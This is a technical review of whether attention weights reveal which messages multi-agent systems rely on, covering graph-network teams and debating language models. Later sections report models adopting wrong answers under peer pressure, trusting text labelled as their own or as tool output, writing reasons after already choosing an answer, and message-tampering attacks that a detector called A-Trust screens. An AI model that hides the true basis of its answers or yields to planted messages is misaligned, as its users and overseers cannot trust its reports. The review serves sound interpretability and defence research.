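Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.9 when all its links are open, 0.8 with only the highlighted links, and 0.3 with only the others. Positive fidelity is 0.6, negative fidelity is 0.1 and the difference is 0.5. Unfaithfulness is about 0.04. Now suppose two teammates send the same warning and the explanation highlights only one of their links. The car may still brake with probability 0.9 whether it keeps only the highlighted links or only the others, so the explanation is sufficient but not necessary, and the difference is 0.

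None of these scores depends on what a message means. A link that delivers a teammate's position scores the same as one that delivers the teammate's speed if both change the action by the same amount.

The scores also measure only a message's effect on the next action. If a message makes an agent turn slightly and so avoid a collision ten steps later, only the slight turn counts. Because Kailas and colleagues average over all timesteps, a step in open space counts as much as a step in the gap.

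### Feeding the weights back in

To test attention this way, researchers have to turn the weights into link strengths. Kailas and colleagues don't specify how their strengths act on the messages, but they used PyTorch Geometric, a software library with public code. For a one-layer network, the library uses the attention weights unchanged as link strengths (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer*). The attention layer multiplies each message by its attention weight (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gatv2_conv*). During a test, the general message code also multiplies the result by the link strength (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*).

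If the researchers relied on this code, each weight acts twice. The explanation and the complement then give the receiver

$$\sum_i \alpha_{ji}^2\, v_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{ji}(1-\alpha_{ji})\, v_i,$$

which add up to the original aggregated message. A weight of 0.7 shrinks to 0.49 and a weight of 0.25 to about 0.06, while a weight of 1 stays at 1.

This favors concentrated attention even when it is no more accurate. Suppose four senders all send 1, and the receiver outputs the aggregated message, which is 1 however it divides its attention. With equal weights, the explanation gives an output of 0.25 and the complement gives 0.75, so the difference in fidelity is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. With all the weight on one sender, the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference is 1.

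Both maps are correct, since each weight equals that sender's contribution to the output. The even map scores badly only because the influence is spread evenly. With the even map, the test also leaves the receiver with a quarter of its usual input, which may be unlike anything it received in training. Rescaling the strengths to restore a total weight of 1 would only partly correct this. It would raise the even map's score from −0.5 to 0, but the concentrated map would still score 1, because its complement has no weight left to rescale.

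### Results with ordinary training

GNNExplainer generally had the best difference in fidelity, followed by attention and then GraphMask. On unfaithfulness, attention was slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine settings and slightly worse in the other four. GraphMask tended to do worst. Kailas and colleagues tested their comparisons for significance but showed the scores only as plots, so the size of the gaps is hard to judge.

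This is a respectable result for attention, because the comparison favors GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer searches for links that preserve the output, which comes close to optimizing negative fidelity and unfaithfulness directly, whereas ordinary training does not adjust attention weights for either measure. But the study does not compare them with random or equal link strengths, which would show how well an uninformative map scores.

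GraphMask's poor result is surprising because it did best in a test with a known answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a graph has more links of one color than of another, so all links of those two colors matter and the rest don't. GraphMask identified the relevant links with an F1 score of 99.4 out of 100, compared with 28.7 for GNNExplainer. Every link GNNExplainer highlighted was relevant, but it found only 16.8% of the relevant links.

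Suppose there are five black links and three blue ones. A single black link is enough to produce the answer "more black", so a method that searches each case separately can keep that link and discard the other seven, even though the network counted all eight. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this *hindsight bias*. GraphMask avoids it by learning one rule for many cases and deciding whether to keep each message without access to the final answer. When they let GraphMask search each case separately, its score fell to 41.2.

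Measuring unfaithfulness would not reveal the mistake, because one black link is enough to reproduce the answer. Measuring positive fidelity would reveal it, because removing that link leaves four black links against three blue ones, so the answer stays the same. This is a good reason to measure necessity as well as sufficiency.

Kailas and colleagues think GraphMask did poorly on their teams because it either keeps a link or drops it, and so cannot represent partial influence. Another reason may be the learned constants, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues added because graph networks can become unstable when links disappear. The fidelity formulas contain only links, so Kailas and colleagues may have left the constants out. If they did, they tested GraphMask's choices under conditions it had not trained for.

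### Penalizing attention entropy

Kailas and colleagues then trained new teams with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i.$$

Here $H$ is the attention entropy, which is highest when a receiver divides its attention evenly among senders and zero when it attends to only one. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, was 10 for blind navigation and 50 for the other two tasks.

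In these teams, attention gave the best explanations. According to the conference summary by Kailas and colleagues, attention beat GNNExplainer across all tasks and team sizes. GNNExplainer's scores improved in some settings but not others. GraphMask's explanations became more sufficient but less necessary, so its difference in fidelity stayed about the same.

The penalty on spread-out attention was strong. In discovery, training rescaled its estimates of how well each action turned out so that their typical size was 1. By comparison, moving from even to fully concentrated attention in a four-agent team lowers the penalty term by about 69. Each agent may well have ended up attending almost entirely to one sender, but the study doesn't report how concentrated attention became.

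### Does lower entropy separate the explanation from its complement?

Kailas and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the penalty. They define the distance between an explanation and its complement as

$$D(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j} |\alpha_{ij} - (1 - \alpha_{ij})| = \sum_{i,j} |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|.$$

They prove that equal weights give the smallest possible distance and show that putting all the weight on one sender gives a larger one. Since equal weights also give the highest entropy, they conclude that lowering the entropy widens the distance.

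The conclusion doesn't follow, because two quantities can share an extreme point and still move in opposite directions elsewhere. For one receiver with $N$ incoming links, the distance depends only on the largest weight $a$:

$$D = N - 2 + 4\max\!\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

It stays at its minimum until one weight exceeds one half. The table shows this for four links. The last column gives the difference in fidelity for the earlier example, where every sender sends 1 and each weight acts twice.

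| Attention weights | Entropy | Distance | Difference in fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 2 | −0.40 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |

Moving from equal weights to (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) lowers the entropy but leaves the distance unchanged. Moving from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) lowers both. Kailas and colleagues notice that the distance is flat close to equal weights and give this as a reason to penalize entropy instead. But the flat region extends to every receiver that gives no sender more than half its attention.

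A strong enough penalty would still push most receivers past one half, so the mistake doesn't undermine the experiment. The larger problem is that the distance compares two sets of weights and doesn't include the messages or the policy. Kailas and colleagues only hypothesize that a greater distance improves explanations.

The last column of the table suggests another reason for the improvement. If the weights act twice, concentrating them raises the score even when the receiver's behavior stays the same and the original attention map was already correct. The better scores therefore don't show that the penalty made attention more accurate.

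Agents can also lower their attention entropy by attending only to themselves. In the design described, an agent's own observation reaches its action through its link to itself. A team that ignored all its messages could therefore get excellent scores, because keeping only these self-links would preserve each agent's action and removing them would leave it with almost nothing to act on. In blind navigation, such agents could still reach their goals, with collisions the only risk. The study can't rule this out because it includes neither a team without communication nor separate scores for links between different agents.

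A fairer test would compare the order of the weights with the measured effect of each link, since concentration alone doesn't change the order.

### What the penalty costs

Kailas and colleagues report little or no loss of performance. This is roughly right overall, but some results changed considerably.

| Task and team size | Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, 4 agents | Reward | 44.5 | 32.1 |
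| Passage, 4 agents | Share of agents that reach their goal | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Passage, 4 agents | Share of episodes without collisions between agents | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Discovery, 3 agents | Steps to finish | 112 | 145 |
| Discovery, 4 agents | Steps to finish | 95 | 135 |
| Discovery, 5 agents | Steps to finish | 113 | 109 |
| Blind navigation, 5 agents | Share of agents that reach their goal | 0.80 | 0.90 |

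With the penalty, the four-agent passage team got everyone through the gap but collided in more episodes, which may be why its reward fell. This is an improvement only if collisions matter little, and for real robots they could matter a great deal. The evidence that searches were slower in discovery is weaker, because episode lengths had standard deviations of more than 100 steps.

The penalty sometimes seemed to help. After 20% of training, 75% of the agents in three-agent navigation teams reached their goals with the penalty, compared with 22% without it. Kailas and colleagues also put agents trained in teams of five into teams of eight, where 45% succeeded with the penalty and 20% without it. Agents that attend to fewer teammates may be less disturbed by extra ones. In these larger teams, attention no longer clearly outperformed GNNExplainer, and either could do better.

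### The same strategy or a different one

A penalty could make attention clearer in two ways. The agents might rely on the same teammates as before and just stop giving small weights to the rest, or they might learn a different way to coordinate that requires attention to fewer teammates.

The passage results fit the second possibility better, since the four-agent teams failed to arrive less often but collided more often. But the study doesn't show how much two teams trained *without* the penalty would differ, so the penalty may not have caused the change. Similar overall performance wouldn't show that the strategy stayed the same either. El reports in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* that different graph transformers can perform similarly on some tasks while information flows through them in distinct patterns.

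Researchers could test this by recording situations from the ordinary team, presenting them to both teams, and measuring how much the receiver's action changes when they remove one link at a time. If the same teammates matter in both teams, the penalty has mostly just made the attention map clearer. If different teammates matter, the clearer map describes only the team trained with the penalty.

That would make the penalty useless for investigating a team already in use, because retraining would replace the team being studied. A different strategy is no drawback when designing a new team, as long as it works well and its attention map is accurate. The designer would still have to check the map with a measure that doesn't give a higher score merely because attention is concentrated.

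### Several rounds of messages

No one seems to have replicated the study by Kailas and colleagues, but related work covers graph networks with more than one layer, which they left out.

Ying and colleagues planted small shapes, such as a five-node "house", in artificial graphs and trained networks to identify each node's role in these shapes, so the links that determine the right label were known. GNNExplainer identified those links more accurately than attention and gradients did, by 17.1% on average. This is weaker evidence against attention than it looks, because they averaged each link's attention weights over all layers.

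Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that averaging is the wrong way to combine layers. They follow every path from a link to the receiver and multiply the weights along it. In their example, node 40 sends to node 27 in both layers of a network. The weight is 0.25 in the last layer, which feeds the output directly. It is 0.9 in the first layer, but what arrives there has to pass through node 27's link to itself, which has a weight of 0.25. The link's total is

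$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475.$$

Averaging the two weights gives 0.575, and taking the larger one, as PyTorch Geometric does by default, gives 0.9.

Shin and colleagues found that their totals were more faithful than averages and matched known answers better. The method does not include the values, and it would need adapting for TarMAC's second round of communication, where an agent carries its own hidden state forward directly as well as through attention.

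### Looking for decisive moments

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) addresses effects beyond the next action, but it looks for critical moments instead of important links. At each step, a second network decides whether an agent follows its policy or acts at random. The aim is to randomize the agent's actions while keeping its total reward close to the original. The critical steps are those where random actions would greatly reduce the reward.

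The measure is reward over many steps, so it can include a collision that happens long after the decision that caused it. But it doesn't show whose message, if any, led to that decision. Researchers could combine the two approaches by first finding the critical steps and then removing links only at those steps, so that hundreds of uneventful steps don't dominate the average.

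## Attention to other agents' messages in language models

Teams of language models usually communicate in plain text, so people can read the messages without a probe. Each agent receives the question, its own earlier answer and the other agents' messages as one document, and writes its reply token by token. It is harder to tell which message an agent relied on, partly because there is no longer a single attention weight for each sender.

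### From one weight to thousands

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention runs between tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that researchers often study, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 sets of attention weights over the preceding text for each new token. Each set is spread across the other agents' messages, the question, the agent's own words and the marker at the start of the text, which often acts as a sink.

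Researchers have to combine the weights on a message's tokens to get one number for the message, and the result can depend on the method. Suppose message A has two tokens with weights of 0.099 and 0.001, and message B has ten tokens with weights of 0.02 each. Message B gets more attention if researchers sum the weights (0.2 versus 0.1), but message A gets more if they average them (0.05 versus 0.02).

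| Method | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Geometric mean | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Papers use three methods to combine the attention weights on individual tokens into one score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* adds up the weights, which favors long messages. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes the ordinary mean over regions of an image. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the weights and takes a root, so a single ignored token can make a whole message's score low.

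Most of these models also were never trained to communicate with each other. In TarMAC, the team's reward shaped both signatures and queries. A debating language model learned its attention mainly by predicting text, and it processes a teammate's argument with the same attention heads it uses for a news article. One exception, *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, adds a separate attention module and trains it to raise accuracy while using fewer tokens. The module can switch individual agents off, and the discussion ends early once most of them are inactive. Some agents exchange something other than text, such as the internal vectors that Zhang and Emu studied, so people can't read their messages either.

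### Why reading the conversation is not enough

Readable messages make copying easier to detect. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) compares an agent's answers with no message, with another agent's original message and with a message that has the opposite conclusion. When the agent would have been right on its own, an incorrect message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the audited harmful cases, the agent adopted the sender's particular wrong answer. This is strong evidence of copying because the researchers know what the agent would have answered without the message. In an ordinary transcript, two agents that agree may have found the answer independently.

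The agent's own explanation is not a reliable guide either. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates between three copies of the same model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in turn. Each agent first answered alone, then read the others' responses and answered again. In a control condition, the agents reconsidered the question the same number of times but saw only their own responses.

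Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading other agents' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that later changed their answer in a debate, 49% to 65%, depending on the model, already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 13% to 35% in the control condition. Many agents therefore seem to choose an answer before writing their reasons, so those reasons may not show which argument changed the answer.

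The origin of an opinion also becomes harder to trace with each round. To measure this, Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent voters three agents are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong. If they are always right or wrong together, $\rho$ is 1 and the three count as one voter. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left them worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control condition.

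### Blocking attention to a message

Batra and colleagues used *attention knockout* to find out how the other agents' messages reach the answer. They set selected attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero, and then ran the model as usual.

Suppose an agent first answered X, and every agent that disagrees with it says Y. The agent's preference for the others' answer is

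$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X).$$

The unit is the logit. At zero the two answers are equally likely, and every increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of Y over X. Batra and colleagues measured $m$ with the messages as written, with neutral filler of the same length in their place, and with attention to the disagreeing messages blocked in every attention layer for all later tokens. The share of the influence that the block removes is

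$$\frac{m_{\text{message}} - m_{\text{blocked}}}{m_{\text{message}} - m_{\text{filler}}}.$$

For example, if $m$ is 1 with the messages and −1 with filler, the messages shift the preference by 2. If blocking lowers $m$ to −0.6, it removes 1.6 of the 2, or 80%.

The block removed 132% of the influence in Llama, 117% in Gemma and 80% in Qwen. In the example, 132% would mean that $m$ falls to −1.64, so the agent favors its first answer even more than it does after reading filler. This can happen because filler still takes up attention, while blocking a message shifts its share of attention to the rest of the text, including the agent's own earlier argument for X. In a control that fits this explanation, Batra and colleagues instead blocked the answer token's attention to part of the agent's own earlier response, and the other agents' influence rose by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma. They treat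 any figure above 100% as all of the effect.

Results near or above 100% are unsurprising for Llama and Gemma. Both models rely on attention to move information between tokens, so completely blocking attention to the messages leaves the answer almost no way to depend on their content. The share would be exactly 100% only if a hidden message and a page of filler led to the same preference. These two results are therefore more a check on the method than a finding about debates.

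The result for Qwen is more informative. Only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 are recurrent, like the network in a TarMAC agent, and can still pass on a message when attention is blocked. The recurrent layers may carry more than the remaining 20%, because the block could overshoot in Qwen as it does in the other two models. The attention maps of such a model therefore show only part of the communication.

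The most obvious attention weights to examine, those of the token where the model gives its answer, can miss most of the influence of other agents' messages, even where all of it travels through attention. When Batra and colleagues blocked only that token's attention to the disagreeing messages, in every attention layer, they removed just 20% to 30% of the influence. They conclude that most of it enters through tokens between the messages and the answer, which in these debates include the agent's own earlier response. The answer token's weights could thus point to the agent's own response when that response already reflects the other agents' arguments. Another possibility is that the influence can reach the answer token by either route, so that blocking one leaves the other open.

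### Finding the layers where the influence takes hold

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) used *activation patching* to locate the influence within the network. In this method, the researcher runs a model twice on different inputs, saves its internal state at one layer during the first run, and inserts that state at the same layer during the second.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 400 multiple-choice humanities questions correctly when it saw only the question, giving each correct answer a probability above 0.8. Adding messages from three other models that all argued for the same wrong answer, followed by a line saying that all three agreed, led it to a wrong answer on 76% of the questions. The probability of the correct answer fell by 0.764 on average.

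Next they copied the state of the last token before the answer from the run without messages into the run with messages.

| Layer of the inserted state | Gain in the probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | None detected |
| 14 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.668 |
| Any layer from 18 on | About 0.74 |

The patch in the last row recovers 96.8% of what the model had lost. Patches at very late layers are bound to work, because a clean state at the final layer produces the clean answer, so the useful evidence is how early the recovery begins. After a patch at layer 12, the following layers corrupt the state again, but after a patch at layer 18 they barely affect it. The wrong arguments therefore change the answer at around layers 14 to 18. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the effect at the same layers in a second model, Mistral-7B.

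In each layer, attention gathers information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. Replacing only attention's output with the clean version raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.230 at layer 14 and by 0.547 at layer 17. Replacing only the feedforward output made no detectable difference. This shows that the effect passes through attention, but not that the answer token puts large weights on the other models' messages. If the tokens in between already contain information from the wrong arguments, their values will differ, and attention's output will change even if the weights stay the same. The knockout results for Llama suggest that this happens, although the two studies used different prompts.

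The tendency to follow other agents does not seem to come from training models to be agreeable. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models from four families before and after that training, under three kinds of pressure. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the models trained only to predict text gave in at least as often as the later versions.

### The same words from a different source

How much an agent relies on a message depends partly on who seems to have written it. Batra and colleagues swapped the contents of two parts of the prompt, one labeled as the agent's own earlier response and the other as another agent's. Labeling the other agent's text as the agent's own shifted the agent's preference toward the answer in that text by 0.75 logits in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma. These shifts multiply the odds of that answer by roughly two in Qwen and almost four in Gemma. Moving the text elsewhere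 in the prompt without changing its label shifted the preference by at most about 0.03 logits.

A sender's stated reliability also affects the preference. Describing the other agent's record on similar questions as strong rather than poor shifted the preference by 0.56 to 1.91 logits. Describing the agent as a professor rather than a member of the public had a smaller effect in all three models, and almost none in Llama.

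Kumarappan and Mujoo changed the label by placing the wrong arguments in different parts of a chat. The table shows the percentage of times the model switched to a wrong answer.

| Where the messages appear | Three strong wrong arguments | Three weak wrong arguments | Two wrong, one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 76 | 30 | 5 |
| As the model's own earlier replies | 98 | 93 | 25 |
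| As the output of a software tool | 98 | 100 | 44 |

Arguments written to be weak were nearly as effective as strong ones when they appeared to be the model's own. A single message giving the correct answer greatly reduced the damage in all three cases. Simply disagreeing and stating the correct answer, without an argument, achieved about 80% to 90% of that reduction. In the debates, by contrast, another agent's reasoning without its final answer affected Qwen about twice as much as the answer alone (1.31 logits against 0.59), although the reasoning may often reveal the answer.

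Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong answer. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Even an arbitrary division into a blue and a green group made a difference.

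Soffer and colleagues then had one participant give the correct answer. When that participant came from the other group and the majority came from the models' own group, the models followed the wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time. Someone reading the conversation would expect the correct message to have the opposite effect. Most of these group effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

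A label could change the model's answer through the attention weights, the values or later processing, and the change alone does not show which. The label's effect may therefore not appear in an attention map.

### Why untrustworthy messages may get more attention

High attention might mean that a model is scrutinizing a message. To study this, He and colleagues collected more than 20,000 messages. Some were sound, and each of the others had one flaw: it was false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. In Llama 3.1 8B, the flawed messages received more attention from the last token than the sound ones did, and more heads gave them high weights. He and colleagues suggest that the model may be dealing with uncertainty or conflict, or detecting errors.

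If they are right, a high attention weight need not mean that the agent accepts the message. But they do not compare the attention on messages that an agent accepted with the attention on messages it rejected. Extra attention evidently doesn't protect agents very well, since an attack that altered messages in transit succeeded 94.6% of the time in one team without any defense. The weight does not show how the model uses what it attends to, just as the most-attended word in a text classifier can be evidence against the answer.

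He and colleagues used this pattern to build a detector called A-Trust. For each message, they average the attention across layers to get one number for each of the 32 head positions. Six simple classifiers, one for each kind of failure, then use these numbers to estimate how likely the message is to be untrustworthy. The classifiers don't have to treat all high attention as a sign of an untrustworthy message, because they can use the whole pattern, including heads that respond more to one kind of failure than to another.

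Across four kinds of attack, four sets of tasks and three ways of connecting the agents, A-Trust flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages. A language model asked to rate the messages caught 50% to 68%. When there was no attack, A-Trust mistakenly flagged 7% to 10% of messages. In the team mentioned above, it cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%. It also raised errors on ordinary questions by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

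The system's results don't come from attention alone, because it also sends uncertain factual claims to another model with access to Google Search. It is also doubtful that particular heads specialize in particular failures. Head 27 in one layer has no special connection to head 27 in the next, so averaging over layers mixes 32 unrelated heads.

A-Trust gives a message to a monitoring model with a generic agent profile and reads that model's attention, rather than the receiving agent's attention during its work. This is a sensible way to screen messages, but it cannot show which ones the receiving agent relied on.

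### Steering attention

If attention affects what an agent does, changing it should change the agent's performance. Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance*, tested this with a system called AGENT-RADAR. It scores each sentence in a team's past conversation by

$$\text{similarity to the current request} \times \lambda_s^{\,d-1} \times \lambda_t^{\,a},$$

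where $d$ is the number of links between the sender and the current agent, $a$ is the message's age in rounds, starting from zero for the latest, and both $\lambda$s are between 0 and 1. If both are 0.8, a sentence with a similarity of 0.9 that came from two links away and is two rounds old scores 0.46. A fresh sentence from a direct neighbor beats it with a similarity of only 0.5. The system keeps the whole conversation but makes the agent emphasize the sentences that score above a threshold.

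The table shows scores out of 100 for teams built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The middle column shows results for a version that repeated the selected sentences in the prompt without steering. Zhang and colleagues ran that version on three of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ordinary team | Sentences repeated | Sentences emphasized by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 72.6 | | 80.8 |
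| 2WikiMultihopQA (similar) | 73.5 | | 80.8 |
| MuSiQue (similar) | 26.9 | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 81.8 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general reasoning) | 64.2 | 63.2 | 69.4 |

On MuSiQue, repeating the sentences accounted for about two thirds of the gain. On the last two benchmarks, repeating them brought no gain, so the improvement there came from steering.

However, the default steering method gives the selected text more influence by adjusting the scores of possible next tokens, not by directly reweighting attention heads. Zhang and colleagues also tried reweighting some heads directly in a Llama model. Scores rose from 10.4 to 15.3 on MuSiQue, from 25.6 to 28.2 on MATH-500 and from 12.4 to 15.2 on MMLU-Pro. These gains are better evidence that changing attention itself can improve performance, although they come from much weaker teams.

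Moving attention weight toward a useful sentence can improve an agent's answer whether the original weights accurately reflected its reliance on the wrong sentences or indicated little about what it was using. An improved answer therefore doesn't establish that attention weights accurately measure what an agent uses.

### Do larger weights mean more influence?

Knockout has a similar limit. It shows that influence travels through attention, but not that a message with a larger weight has more influence. Suppose an agent puts 30% of its attention on agent 2's message and 10% on agent 3's, and blocking both removes all outside influence. Agent 3's message may still account for all of that influence, if agent 2 only repeated what the receiving agent already believed. To test whether larger weights mean more influence, researchers have to remove each message separately and compare the effects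 with the weights.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* makes this comparison for passages of a supplied text. It hides each part with a probability of one half and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give its original answer. A plain average over all heads predicted these effects well for some models but poorly for others, including Phi-3.5-mini. With a learned coefficient $\theta$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, the score of a passage $i$ is

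$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the head's total attention to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

Suppose one attention head puts a weight of 0.6 on passage A and 0.1 on passage B, while another puts 0.1 on A and 0.8 on B. The plain average favors B, 0.45 to 0.35. If hiding passages shows that only the first head's attention predicts the answer, the second head gets a coefficient near zero and A scores higher. Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 rounds of hiding each. After that, the model's attention weights were enough to score new answers, and coefficients learned on general material worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

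Those passages came from documents and the model's own reasoning, not from other agents. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) report the closest result for conversations between models in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They studied groups of models that talk without a set topic and gradually settle into a narrow range of ideas. In Llama 3 8B, they looked at induction heads, which find an earlier sequence in the text and promote its continuation. In rounds where these heads retrieved earlier text more strongly, they also promoted it more strongly as the next output (correlation 0.623).

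This correlation links attention directly to effect, but the evidence is narrow. The reported p-value of 0.0033 implies only about 20 data points. Kong and colleagues also compared rounds rather than senders, so the correlation doesn't show that the most-attended of several agents has the most influence. They chose attention heads known for copying, so these heads' attention should be unusually easy to interpret.

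Unsteered attention can also help trace mistakes. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that first gives every step of a failed task an error score. Later steps often look worse because they inherit an earlier mistake, so the method uses attention patterns to attribute part of their error to the steps they depended on. It identified the decisive step better than competing methods did. Attention therefore contains some information about which steps depend on which, but the result doesn't show how accurate any single link is.

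No one seems to have compared attention with the effect of removing each message in a debate between language models. A three-agent debate would be a poor test because each agent reads only two others, so even a random ranking is right half the time. In larger groups, removing one message at a time could make most of them look unimportant, as with duplicate warnings from two cars. Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, in which a model debated four others, illustrate this problem. The model gave in on 13% of questions when three of the others argued for the wrong answer and one for the correct answer, but on 80% when all four argued for the wrong answer. Hiding random subsets of messages, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* does with passages, would be a better test.
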